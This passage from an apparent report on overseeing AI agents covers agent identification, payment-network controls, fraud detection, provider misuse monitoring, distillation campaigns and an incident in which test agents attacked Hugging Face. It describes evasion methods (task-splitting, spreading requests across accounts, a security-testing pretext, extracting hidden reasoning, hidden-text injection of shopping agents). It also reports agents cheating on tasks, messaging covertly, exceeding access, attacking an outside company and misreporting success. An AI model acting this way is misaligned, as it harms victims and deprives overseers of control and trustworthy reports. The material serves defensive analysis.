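Platforms can also make identification attractive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes separate channels for agents, with simpler interfaces and higher request limits than the ordinary website. A platform could require an ID on these channels and close them in an emergency without locking people out. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that such channels would be easier to promote while agents still struggled with websites designed for people. As agents improve, the channels have to offer more in return. For companies,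 access to customers may be enough of an incentive. A supplier that wants orders from a large retailer's agents will probably accept whatever ID the retailer requires.

Some agents will avoid identification even when the law requires it, and websites and companies are already fighting in court over undeclared agents. Identifiers therefore make it easier to hold honest owners responsible for mistakes, which matters a good deal if most harm comes from malfunctions, but they are much less effective against people who plan harm.

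### Proving a fact without giving a name

An agent that shops, books medical appointments and looks up the news reveals a lot about its owner, even if its ID doesn't include a name. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, websites can combine their records of it, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across the web. The provider may also keep a database that links IDs to customers, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use IDs to pick out agents worth hijacking.

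IDs could also lead to unfair treatment. If a platform found that certain kinds of users had more incidents, it might refuse access to the agents of all such users, including those who had done nothing wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this with software for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English.

Platforms can reduce these risks by asking for IDs only where an agent could do serious damage, such as in large financial transactions. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that the CFTC already collects identifying information about traders whose volume exceeds a threshold. The paper also proposes giving investigators only as much detail as they need. A regulator studying how many agents trade shares can work with totals, while one investigating a particular fraud may need a name.

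A more ambitious solution is for the agent to prove a relevant fact about its owner without revealing who the owner is. The lamp supplier might want to deal only with registered businesses. A business registry could check the shop once and give it a signed digital credential. The shop's agent could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The supplier would learn that the shop is registered, but not which shop it is. The supplier will need an address to deliver the lamps, so the shop stays anonymous only while its agent compares prices.

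An anonymous customer could still come back under a new identity after every ban. To prevent that, the credential can include a secret number, from which the agent computes a different pseudonym for each website:

pseudonym = Hash(secret number, website's name)

A hash function turns its input into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The agent also proves that the secret number it used comes from a valid credential, without revealing the number. The shop always has the same pseudonym at lamps.example, so that website can keep it banned. It has an unrelated pseudonym at every other website, so the websites can't tell from the codes that they are dealing with the same shop. The registry has to issue only one credential to each business, or a banned shop could ask for another.

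This protects privacy by giving up the ability to follow an agent across platforms. In the forum example, the forums would report several unrelated pseudonyms, and nobody would know that a single agent was behind all the spam. An intermediary could keep the information needed to link them and use it only after a serious complaint, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. But the intermediary would then have a database that hackers and governments would want.

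How much privacy to give up should therefore depend on what the agent is doing. Separate pseudonyms seem sufficient for reading websites and comparing prices. A stock exchange can reasonably ask for an ID that investigators can trace to an owner, because brokers already have to identify their customers. Ordinary purchases are in between. A shop can often manage without the buyer's name, but the company that issued the payment card already has it.

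## Payment networks and purchases made by agents

The bank that issued a payment card already knows the cardholder's name, address and spending history. When an agent uses the card, the bank also needs to know whether the cardholder wanted that purchase, and card payments were not designed to carry that information.

### One purchase and four chances to refuse it

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy headphones for no more than $200, and the agent finds a pair for $199. Four organisations handle the card payment, and each can stop it.

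The merchant knows the most about the order. It has the list of items, the delivery address and a log of the agent's web requests, and it can block the agent or refuse the sale. The merchant's bank, known as the acquirer, receives the amount and the card details but usually no list of items. It knows how often the merchant's past customers complained, and it can decline the payment or close the merchant's account.

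A payment network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the payment request from the acquirer to the cardholder's bank. It has records of the same card's purchases at many merchants, and of the same merchant's sales to customers of thousands of banks. It can refuse some payments itself, but it usually adds a fraud score and passes the request on.

The cardholder's bank, known as the issuer, makes the final decision. It can approve the payment, decline it or ask the owner to confirm it. Under AP2, a payment protocol that Google launched in 2025, the merchant can also require confirmation (*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*). The owner confirms the payment somewhere the agent does not control, such as a banking app.

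All this takes seconds, but the owner can usually dispute the charge for months afterwards. The long dispute period helps because none of the four organisations ordinarily receives the owner's instruction, so they cannot check the purchase against it. The issuer gets the same request for $199 from an electronics shop whether the agent chose the headphones the owner asked for or a coffee machine.

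### Fraud scores when the buyer is software

Fraud-scoring software compares each payment with past ones and estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent. It takes some inputs from the payment request, such as the amount, the type of shop and the time since the card's last use. Others come from the merchant's website, where scripts can record the buyer's device, typing rhythm and time spent on the page.

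Visa values some of this data enough to pay for it. PayPal's *April 2026 RELEASE GUIDE* describes a US programme, started in April, under which an online credit card payment qualifies for a fee reduction of 0.1% if the merchant shares the buyer's device ID, IP address, email address and billing address. Visa charges 0.05% to take part, so the merchant's side saves about 10 cents on the headphones.

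If the agent runs on a rented server, the email and billing addresses are still the owner's, but the device and IP address belong to a data centre that thousands of other agents may use. An agent that orders through an API has no typing rhythm and may read the product page in only two seconds.

Speed used to be a useful warning sign. Suppose 90% of fraudulent purchases, but only 2% of honest ones, happen within ten seconds of the buyer opening the page. (These figures are invented.) A fraudulent purchase is then 45 times as likely to be quick as an honest one. If agents make 20% of honest purchases, and all of those are quick, the numbers change:

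- Honest purchases that are quick: 20% + 80% × 2% = 21.6%
- Fraudulent compared with honest: 90% ÷ 21.6% ≈ 4 times as likely to be quick

Agents are still far from a 20% share. Research that Mastercard cited in July put them at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). At that share, the 45 falls only to about 38. A merchant that attracts many agents will have the problem much sooner than the network as a whole.

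Agents can also make an honest owner's spending look suspicious. An agent that searches for the lowest price may buy at 3 a.m. from a shop the owner has never used, as a thief with a stolen card might.

One solution is to collect the signals earlier. AP2 has an optional field for risk data gathered when the owner approves the agent's task. The owner is still using a phone at that point, so the device and typing rhythm provide useful information.

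### Putting the owner's permission into the payment

AP2 records permission in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate shows the merchant which items the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the banks and the payment network what the agent may spend. If the owner is present, they approve the final purchase. If they will be away, they approve an "open" mandate with limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific purchase within those limits.

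AP2's *Payment Mandate* has an example with the same amounts as the headphone purchase. The open mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to one named merchant and expires after an hour. It also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the matching private key. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed mandate with these fields:

- **Payee:** the merchant's name and website
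- **Amount:** 19900 US cents
- **Payment instrument:** a card ending in 4242
- **Transaction ID:** a code computed from the merchant's signed checkout, which ties the payment to one order without revealing the items

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary code, without a language model, has to check the purchase against the limits.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, by contrast, mainly helps merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. It builds on Web Bot Auth, the signed web requests described earlier. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, an agent registers with Visa and adds a tag to each signed request that shows whether it is browsing or paying. The agent can also send details of the payment and of the owner's account with the merchant. It signs these with its own key, according to Legal Context Protocol's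 *Visa TAP Integration*, so the merchant has to rely on the agent's account of what the owner wants.

Mastercard Agent Pay uses the same kind of signed request. It also gives the agent a token, a substitute card number that Mastercard can set controls on. In March, Fourez (2026) announced an addition called Verifiable Intent in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Mastercard developed it with Google and planned to build it into Agent Pay within months. Verifiable Intent links the signatures of the issuer, the owner and the agent.

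| | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Google's AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The agent | The issuer confirms the owner's identity, the owner signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase | The owner or the agent's provider signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase |
| Limits in the signed data | None on spending; a tag for browsing or paying | Merchants, items, amounts, budgets and repeat purchases | Merchants, amounts, budgets, dates and repeat purchases |
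| What the network can learn of the owner's intent | Very little beyond which agent is acting | The payment limits, with more detail available in a dispute | The payment limits, but not the items |

Even the two fuller schemes tell the network the limits on a purchase but not the reasons for it. The network can learn that the owner allowed $200 at this shop, but a requirement such as "noise-cancelling" appears, at best, in the part sent to the merchant. AP2's record can also be weaker evidence of the owner's wishes than it seems, because AP2 accepts a signature from an approved agent provider in place of the owner's. In AP2's own example, the key that signs the limits is labelled as the provider's. Such a signature proves what the provider recorded, but the provider may have misunderstood the owner.

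Budgets that cover several purchases are harder to enforce because somebody has to keep a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an owner who allows $300 a month for groceries. Suppose the agent spends $70, $90 and $80 at three shops and then tries to spend $75 at a fourth. The last purchase would bring the total to $315, but the fourth shop knows only about the $75.

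EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, proposed shared "Intent Services" in a draft framework in September. Banks and merchants could use them to look up what an agent's owner had authorised and how much of it the agent had used. The services would also hold a detailed record of the owner's plans, so access to them would need limits.

### Many partners and few purchases

Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October and expected to double that number within months. But its chief executive said that agent purchases would remain "very small" compared with the rest of its business over the coming year, Hobart-Williams reported. According to research that Mastercard cited, agents accounted for 0.2% of online spending, half their share of transactions, so the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. Visa expects automatic payment of companies'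 invoices to be among the first uses to become common.

Breeden said in June that consumers had mostly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves. A Visa survey published in September found that only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments.

Payment networks are preparing for agents to make many more purchases. Mastercard has formed a broad partnership with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Mastercard also wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the cards customers have already chosen. This benefits Mastercard's business and also helps with surveillance. If an agent company paid with its own card and billed the agent's owner later, the owner's bank would have no record of the individual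 shops.

Card payments still lack a common marker for agent purchases. AP2 allows such a marker, but EMVCo has said only that it may consider an industry-wide version. Until a common marker exists, a network can count the purchases that pass through its own agent scheme but will miss those made by agents that fill in an ordinary checkout page.

### How Visa polices merchants and their banks

Visa does not supervise most merchants directly. It holds their acquirers responsible, through a set of rules called the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program. Visa (2025) defines the main measure, which covers online and other remote payments over a month:

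ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

| Who is over the limit | Ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 1.5% or more | $8 |
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8 |

These limits apply in most regions, and only when fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 in the month. The merchant limit was 2.2% in many of those regions until April 2026. Fees start once a merchant or acquirer has gone over a limit more than once in 12 months, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com. Visa charges the acquirer, which can pass the cost on to the merchant.

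Suppose an online store makes 120,000 Visa sales a month to people and receives 600 complaints (fraud reports or disputes), a ratio of 0.5%. It then opens to agents, which make another 30,000 purchases. Their owners complain about 6% of them, often because the agent bought the wrong thing:

- Complaints: 600 + 1,800 = 2,400
- Sales: 120,000 + 30,000 = 150,000
- Ratio: 2,400 ÷ 150,000 = 1.6%

The store is now over the limit. If it stays there once fees apply, and its acquirer is within its own limits, it will owe $19,200 a month (2,400 × $8). That is about 68 cents for each of the 28,200 agent sales that nobody complained about, so the store might prefer to pay. It would also bear the cost of the disputed goods.

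The acquirer has more reason to act. If it handles 3 million transactions a month with a ratio of 0.48%, the store's agent customers alone would raise that ratio to about 0.53%. Every merchant it serves whose own ratio is 0.5% or more could then face a $4 fee per complaint. The acquirer would probably tell the store to fix the problem or block agents.

The store can also lower its ratio by refunding customers sooner, because Visa generally leaves out disputes that a merchant settles through an approved process before they become formal. Settling 200 complaints this way would bring the ratio below 1.5%. Customers would get their money back faster, but the ratio would give Visa less evidence that the agents were making mistakes.

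The programme has no ratio for AI agents or the companies that run them. If a badly designed agent makes 1% of the purchases at each of thousands of merchants, and 6% of its purchases lead to complaints, it adds less than 0.06 percentage points to each merchant's ratio. A network could calculate a ratio for every registered agent and remove the worst from its directory, but it would first need a reliable marker on each agent's purchases.

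### Three failures

Card networks have the most experience with stolen credentials. A thief who buys a list of card numbers often tests them with small payments, and a network can detect this pattern across many merchants. A stolen agent token or mandate is harder to use than a stolen card number because the thief also needs the right key or has to stay within the token's controls.

Fraud is harder to detect when a thief takes over the owner's account with the agent's provider, because the agent still signs every purchase correctly and from its usual servers. The network may still notice unusual amounts or shops, and would probably catch much of this fraud, though often after the first few purchases. The owner's spending limits cap the loss.

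A payment network is much less likely to catch a manipulated agent that stays within its limits. Suppose hidden text on a web page persuades the agent to buy $199 headphones from a fake shop that never sends them. The signature is valid and the amount is below the owner's $200 limit. A list of allowed merchants would stop the payment, but an owner who wants the best price may not have set one.

The network would learn of the fraud mainly from complaints, perhaps weeks later. A fake shop could take 1,400 payments of $199 in a month, or $278,600 in total, and stay below Visa's minimum of 1,500 complaints even if every victim complained. The shop's acquirer should notice much sooner, since a shop where every customer complains is easy to spot. But if a real shop tricks agents into buying its $199 headphones when a $120 pair would have been better, most of the agents' owners will never find out.

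The final test is a case in which thousands of agents make the same mistaken purchase. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks in which customers did not state all their needs. The models failed 42.8% of attempts and still made a purchase in 54% of those failures. So in about 23% of all attempts, a model bought something unsuitable or bought without finding out what the customer needed. The tasks were meant to be difficult, so this is not an estimate of how often real purchases go wrong.

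Models that had passed a task often failed it on another attempt, so their mistakes may be spread over many products. But a shared source of error could lead many agents to buy the same wrong product. Suppose a shop wrongly lists a charger as compatible with a popular laptop, and 5,000 agents buy one in a day. The payment network would record a surge at one merchant, but a successful promotion could cause the same surge, and the network's records wouldn't show that the purchases were chargers.

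Refunds would be an earlier clue than disputes, because owners may start returning the chargers within days. Refunds also go through the network, so if agents' purchases carried a marker, the network could notice that buyers who used agents were returning far more than other customers of the same shop. The shop could notice even sooner, because it knows which product is coming back.

### Stablecoin payments

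A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, records who holds the tokens. Stablecoins suit agents that pay a cent for a single piece of data, because the fee on a card payment would be far more than that. A protocol called x402, which Coinbase developed, lets a website answer an agent's request with a price. The agent then signs a transfer and repeats the request.

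The card companies expect to coexist with this system. Visa has worked with Coinbase to make its agent protocol compatible with x402, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. AP2 also has a sample that uses x402.

But a stablecoin transfer doesn't need a bank's approval. The computers that maintain the ledger record the transfer if the signature is valid and the balance is large enough. Once it is final, the owner has no card issuer to complain to and can only ask the recipient for the money back.

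Anyone can usually read the ledger of cryptocurrency payments, so outsiders can see more about them than about card purchases. If 5,000 agents paid the same wrong address, a stranger could notice within minutes. The stranger couldn't stop the payments, though, and might not be able to tell who owned the address, since anyone can create one for almost nothing.

The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens at an address, but a quick thief may exchange them first, and some stablecoins have no issuer with that power. A company that holds the owner's wallet can refuse to sign a transfer. If the owner controls the wallet directly, only limits built into the wallet can stop the agent.

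For small payments, such limits may be enough. If the price collector that got stuck in a loop had paid one cent for each of its 50,000 requests, it would have spent $500 in an hour. A $20 limit would have stopped it after 2,000 requests. For larger purchases, the buyer can put the money in escrow until the goods arrive. But if the buyer and seller disagree about whether the goods match the order, somebody has to decide who gets the money. Deciding such disputes is much of what a card network and its banks already do.

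## AI companies monitoring the use of their models

Unlike a bank or an exchange, a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually knows what an agent's owner asked for. It also receives the web pages the agent has read and has the model's reasoning, which is the text the model writes before it answers. Customers often see only a summary of this reasoning.

The provider knows much less about how the output is used. If an agent writes a fake news story, the provider has the text but no record of who published or read it. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, says the company can no longer observe an influence operation once it goes live. Users occasionally reveal what happened. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed.

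### From sign-up to suspension

Monitoring starts when a customer opens an account. The provider typically has an email address, an IP address and perhaps a phone number or payment card. Anthropic can demand proof of identity if an account seems to resell access or operate from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But people can get around identity checks. One criminal group sent people to a copy of a company's verification page, relayed their answers to the real page and took over the verified session.

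Classifiers are programs, often small AI models, that score a single request or reply for a particular kind of harm and can block it immediately. Anthropic also uses probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Only a company that runs the model can do this. Some requests are equally useful for good and bad purposes. Anthropic's biology classifier let through most of a project on animal venoms that could have produced either painkillers or paralysing agents. This was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons.

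An agent can work for hours, and its exchanges may be harmful only in combination. Sumers and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic deals with this. A model summarises each exchange, then summarises the summaries to show what the whole session was for. This can expose click fraud, in which an agent clicks on advertisements all day and no single click looks wrong. But a summary can leave out an important detail.

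The provider then looks for groups of accounts that share a payment method, an internet address or unusual wording. Human investigators read the most suspicious conversations and check them against public information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's own detection tools, outside partners and public sources as starting points for cases.

Finally, the provider can suspend the accounts, which stops everything the model was doing through them. The attacker keeps any stolen passwords, and any hidden programs stay in place, so the victims also need to know about the attack.

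### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

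The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or trying a password, which looked legitimate on their own. The length of the activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. At its peak, Claude was handling several requests a second, far more than a person could type, but many honest companies' software also sends requests that fast.

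Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation. They banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The report gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers had before anyone noticed, though it was long enough to steal data.

The investigators couldn't simply trust Claude's record of the attack. Claude sometimes told the attackers it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a discovery. A provider that relies on a model's own account of its success could warn organisations about break-ins that never happened.

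### What raised the alarm in 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These examples show how differently cases can start:

| Activity | First signal | How long it had run | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio scripts in the Central African Republic | A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force | Not stated | Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it |
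| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Nearly identical articles on the sites within three minutes | Several months | A ban, after at least 8,913 articles |
| A grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | The biology classifier blocked the request | Not stated | Bans, but the operator was back within days |
| Data theft by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen access key | Bans and contact with victims and authorities |

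Outside tips exposed two of the report's nine influence operations: the radio scripts and a set of Kenyan political posts. The tip about the Kenyan posts came from OpenAI. Anthropic's own systems had apparently missed both operations. These reports contain no estimate of how much misuse the companies miss.

Attacks can also move faster than an AI company can investigate them. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Only an automatic block would have helped that victim, though an investigation that takes days can still protect later ones.

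AI providers can learn a lot about an operation when its members use a chatbot to write internal reports. In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that used a front organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating the campaign's content. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, whose users had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they avoided detection. Such reports are useful leads, but operators may exaggerate their success to their superiors.

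A small clue can also start a large investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how some AI-generated social media posts led investigators to a supposed expert institute in Israel. Its website was full of copied academic work and had an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia.

### Work divided among accounts and models

Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts across 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later sessions.

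Suppose a provider investigates any account that makes at least 20 suspicious security requests in a month. An attacker who sends 200 such requests from one account that month will be investigated. If the attacker splits them evenly across 40 accounts, each account makes only five and stays below the limit. But if the provider can link the accounts, it counts all 200 requests together and investigates.

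But 40 students on a computer security course might also make five such requests each from the same university network, so a shared internet address is weak evidence that accounts belong together. An unusual way of working is much stronger evidence, because few unrelated customers would share it. For example, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program that asked for batches of exactly 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts.

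Linking accounts to activity elsewhere can also help AI companies identify misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions an email address that someone had used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. But linking can also flag accounts that have done nothing harmful themselves. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a Russian team building software for attack drones, though eight of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work.

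Misuse is harder to counter when it is divided among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, Claude played over 4,700 invented people and exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones. Another company's model suggested replies for the paid workers who handled video calls, and a third model made the pictures.

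The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Even flawless monitoring of every conversation might have missed the fraud, because the false advertising was in the app stores. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found. Sharing information this way is the main remedy when no provider can see all the evidence.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

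Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Large-scale distillation of a competitor's model without permission has become the clearest example of misuse that a provider can detect only by looking across many accounts.

Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns of this kind to several Chinese companies. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Two others were by the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company Moonshot, which forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. If each company spread its requests evenly, the daily averages per account were:

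- **Alibaba, on the peak day:** 3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860
- **Xiaomi, over 20 days:** 400,000 ÷ (1,500 × 20) ≈ 13
- **Moonshot, over 10 days:** 300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10) ≈ 6

The number of requests is a poor guide for monitoring, since a busy coding agent can easily make 860 a day and many people make more than six a day by hand. The content of the requests was no better a guide in Moonshot's case, because the questions came from real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model.

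The extraction itself left better traces. Alibaba added the same text to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between special markers. Moonshot saved a coded reference to Claude's hidden reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, reports a similar trick, in which the operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking its encryption. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July, almost three months before it told the public.

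Banning accounts one at a time achieves little here. Even when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. OpenAI now bans whole networks, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on a paper OpenAI published in November.

Providers also try to make stolen answers less useful by showing customers only summaries of a model's reasoning. In an experiment that 新智元 describes, OpenAI trained copies of one model on either the full reasoning or the summaries. The copies trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects trade secrets and also makes it harder for a copied model to acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards.

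Linking accounts to each other is easier than working out who controls them. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from Xiaomi and another Chinese company, DeepSeek, because all three used the same resellers. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence linking part of its case to Moonshot. Anthropic published more detail and expressed high confidence, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and nobody outside Anthropic can check its account records.

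### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Comparing accounts on this scale means analysing the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to do this with less intrusion:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups the ones that are close together.
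3. A model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations.
4. The model arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, and a further check removes private details that have slipped through.

With Anthropic's Clio, an analyst can learn what many people are asking for, such as help with tax forms, without reading any conversations. In 2024 Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke the company's rules.

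The privacy protections make Clio less useful for finding rare misuse. If the system hid every group with fewer than 50 accounts, for example, the 29 accounts in Bangladesh would never appear. Removing details from the summaries can also remove the clue an investigator needs, such as a web address shared by two accounts.

Clio's descriptions also don't identify anyone, so Anthropic can't ban a network without tracing the group back to its accounts. It allows a small number of authorised staff to do this for safety work. Those users' privacy then depends on Anthropic enforcing its own rules about who may look.

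### Traffic that the provider cannot examine

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider deletes their text soon after answering. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't reread it later, and comparing sessions becomes much harder. These agreements protect confidential work, such as a law firm's. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application used one to hide what its customers, many of them virologists, were asking. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data and checking who the user is.

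Resellers also hide users from AI companies. They open accounts in bulk or buy stolen keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account, and resell the access. To the AI company, a reseller's users can look like a single customer making requests on unusually varied subjects. One reseller relayed tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers to Claude within days. One of those customers used it to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

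When someone uses stolen keys, their activity appears to come from the keys' owners. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief but may also shut down the owner's business software.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap in monitoring, because anyone can download them and run them without a provider. A company that rents out computers to run them could still monitor its customers, but nobody monitors a model on the user's own machine. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system itself ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account ended the design work but didn't shut the system down.

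Attackers already exploit these gaps. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

Monitoring still helps if it pushes harmful users towards weaker models. One researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu ended up using only Anthropic's least capable models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave little more than clerical help. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated in December that the best open alternative trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. If the gap is the same for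 dangerous skills, blocking someone from a leading model delays them by about three months.

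## Cloud hosts, code hubs and websites as detectors

People who run an open model on their own computer avoid monitoring by a model provider, but their agents still need other companies' servers to do much harm online. Those companies rarely see an agent's instructions or reasoning, so they have to judge it by what it does. The best-documented case, from July 2026, involved OpenAI's agents.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

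Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data and code. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. Some concluded that Hugging Face might hold useful material and attacked it without being told to.

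The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a software store they shared inside OpenAI, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at the safety lab Redwood Research. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

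| Date | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the shared messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing reported |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and they let the test continue | Nothing reported |
| July 5 | Staff found an administrator-level break-in to the software store and shut it down | Nothing reported |
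| July 7 | Testing resumed after repairs | Nothing reported |
| July 10 | No alert reported | It rejected some of the agents' requests as coming from bots |
| July 11–13 | No alert reported | Security tools raised signals, and staff locked the agents out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement | It announced an attack by autonomous agents but did not know whose model they used |
| July 17 | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had exposed its data | It received OpenAI's question |
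| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity in its own systems, and staff began stopping the tests | Nothing new reported |
| July 20 | It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and recognised the agents as its own | It had already replaced two of those credentials, and an OpenAI server's name was in its evidence |

OpenAI, which owned the attacking agents, asked the victim, Hugging Face, what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the question to July 16. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

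### The alerts that OpenAI misjudged

The June 27 alert was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which ones respond. OpenAI's staff correctly traced it to the ExploitGym agents and also found that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

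In the staff's defense, a hacking test is bound to set off alarms designed to detect hacking, so most alerts from it will be harmless. But the task was to exploit a particular flaw in a target program, and the messages and the use of the store as a route through the network were not part of that task.

The evidence was stronger by July 5. The agents had sent the store so many requests that it stopped working, and staff who investigated found a new user account and other changes that only an administrator could make. They repaired the flaws they knew about and restarted testing two days later. Agents reached the internet again within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the messages were, although one of its teams had seen them in May.

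Stopping the test on June 27 would have given OpenAI two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. That might not have prevented the break-in, because a later test of the same model would have included the same impossible tasks.

On July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents can also target a monitoring system if it runs inside the environment it watches.

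### What Hugging Face could detect

According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the company later reconstructed 17,613 actions. About 44% of them took place on Saturday, July 11. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts and reports that several of the company's security tools raised signals during the attack. But the system did not rank the signals as serious enough or combine them in time.

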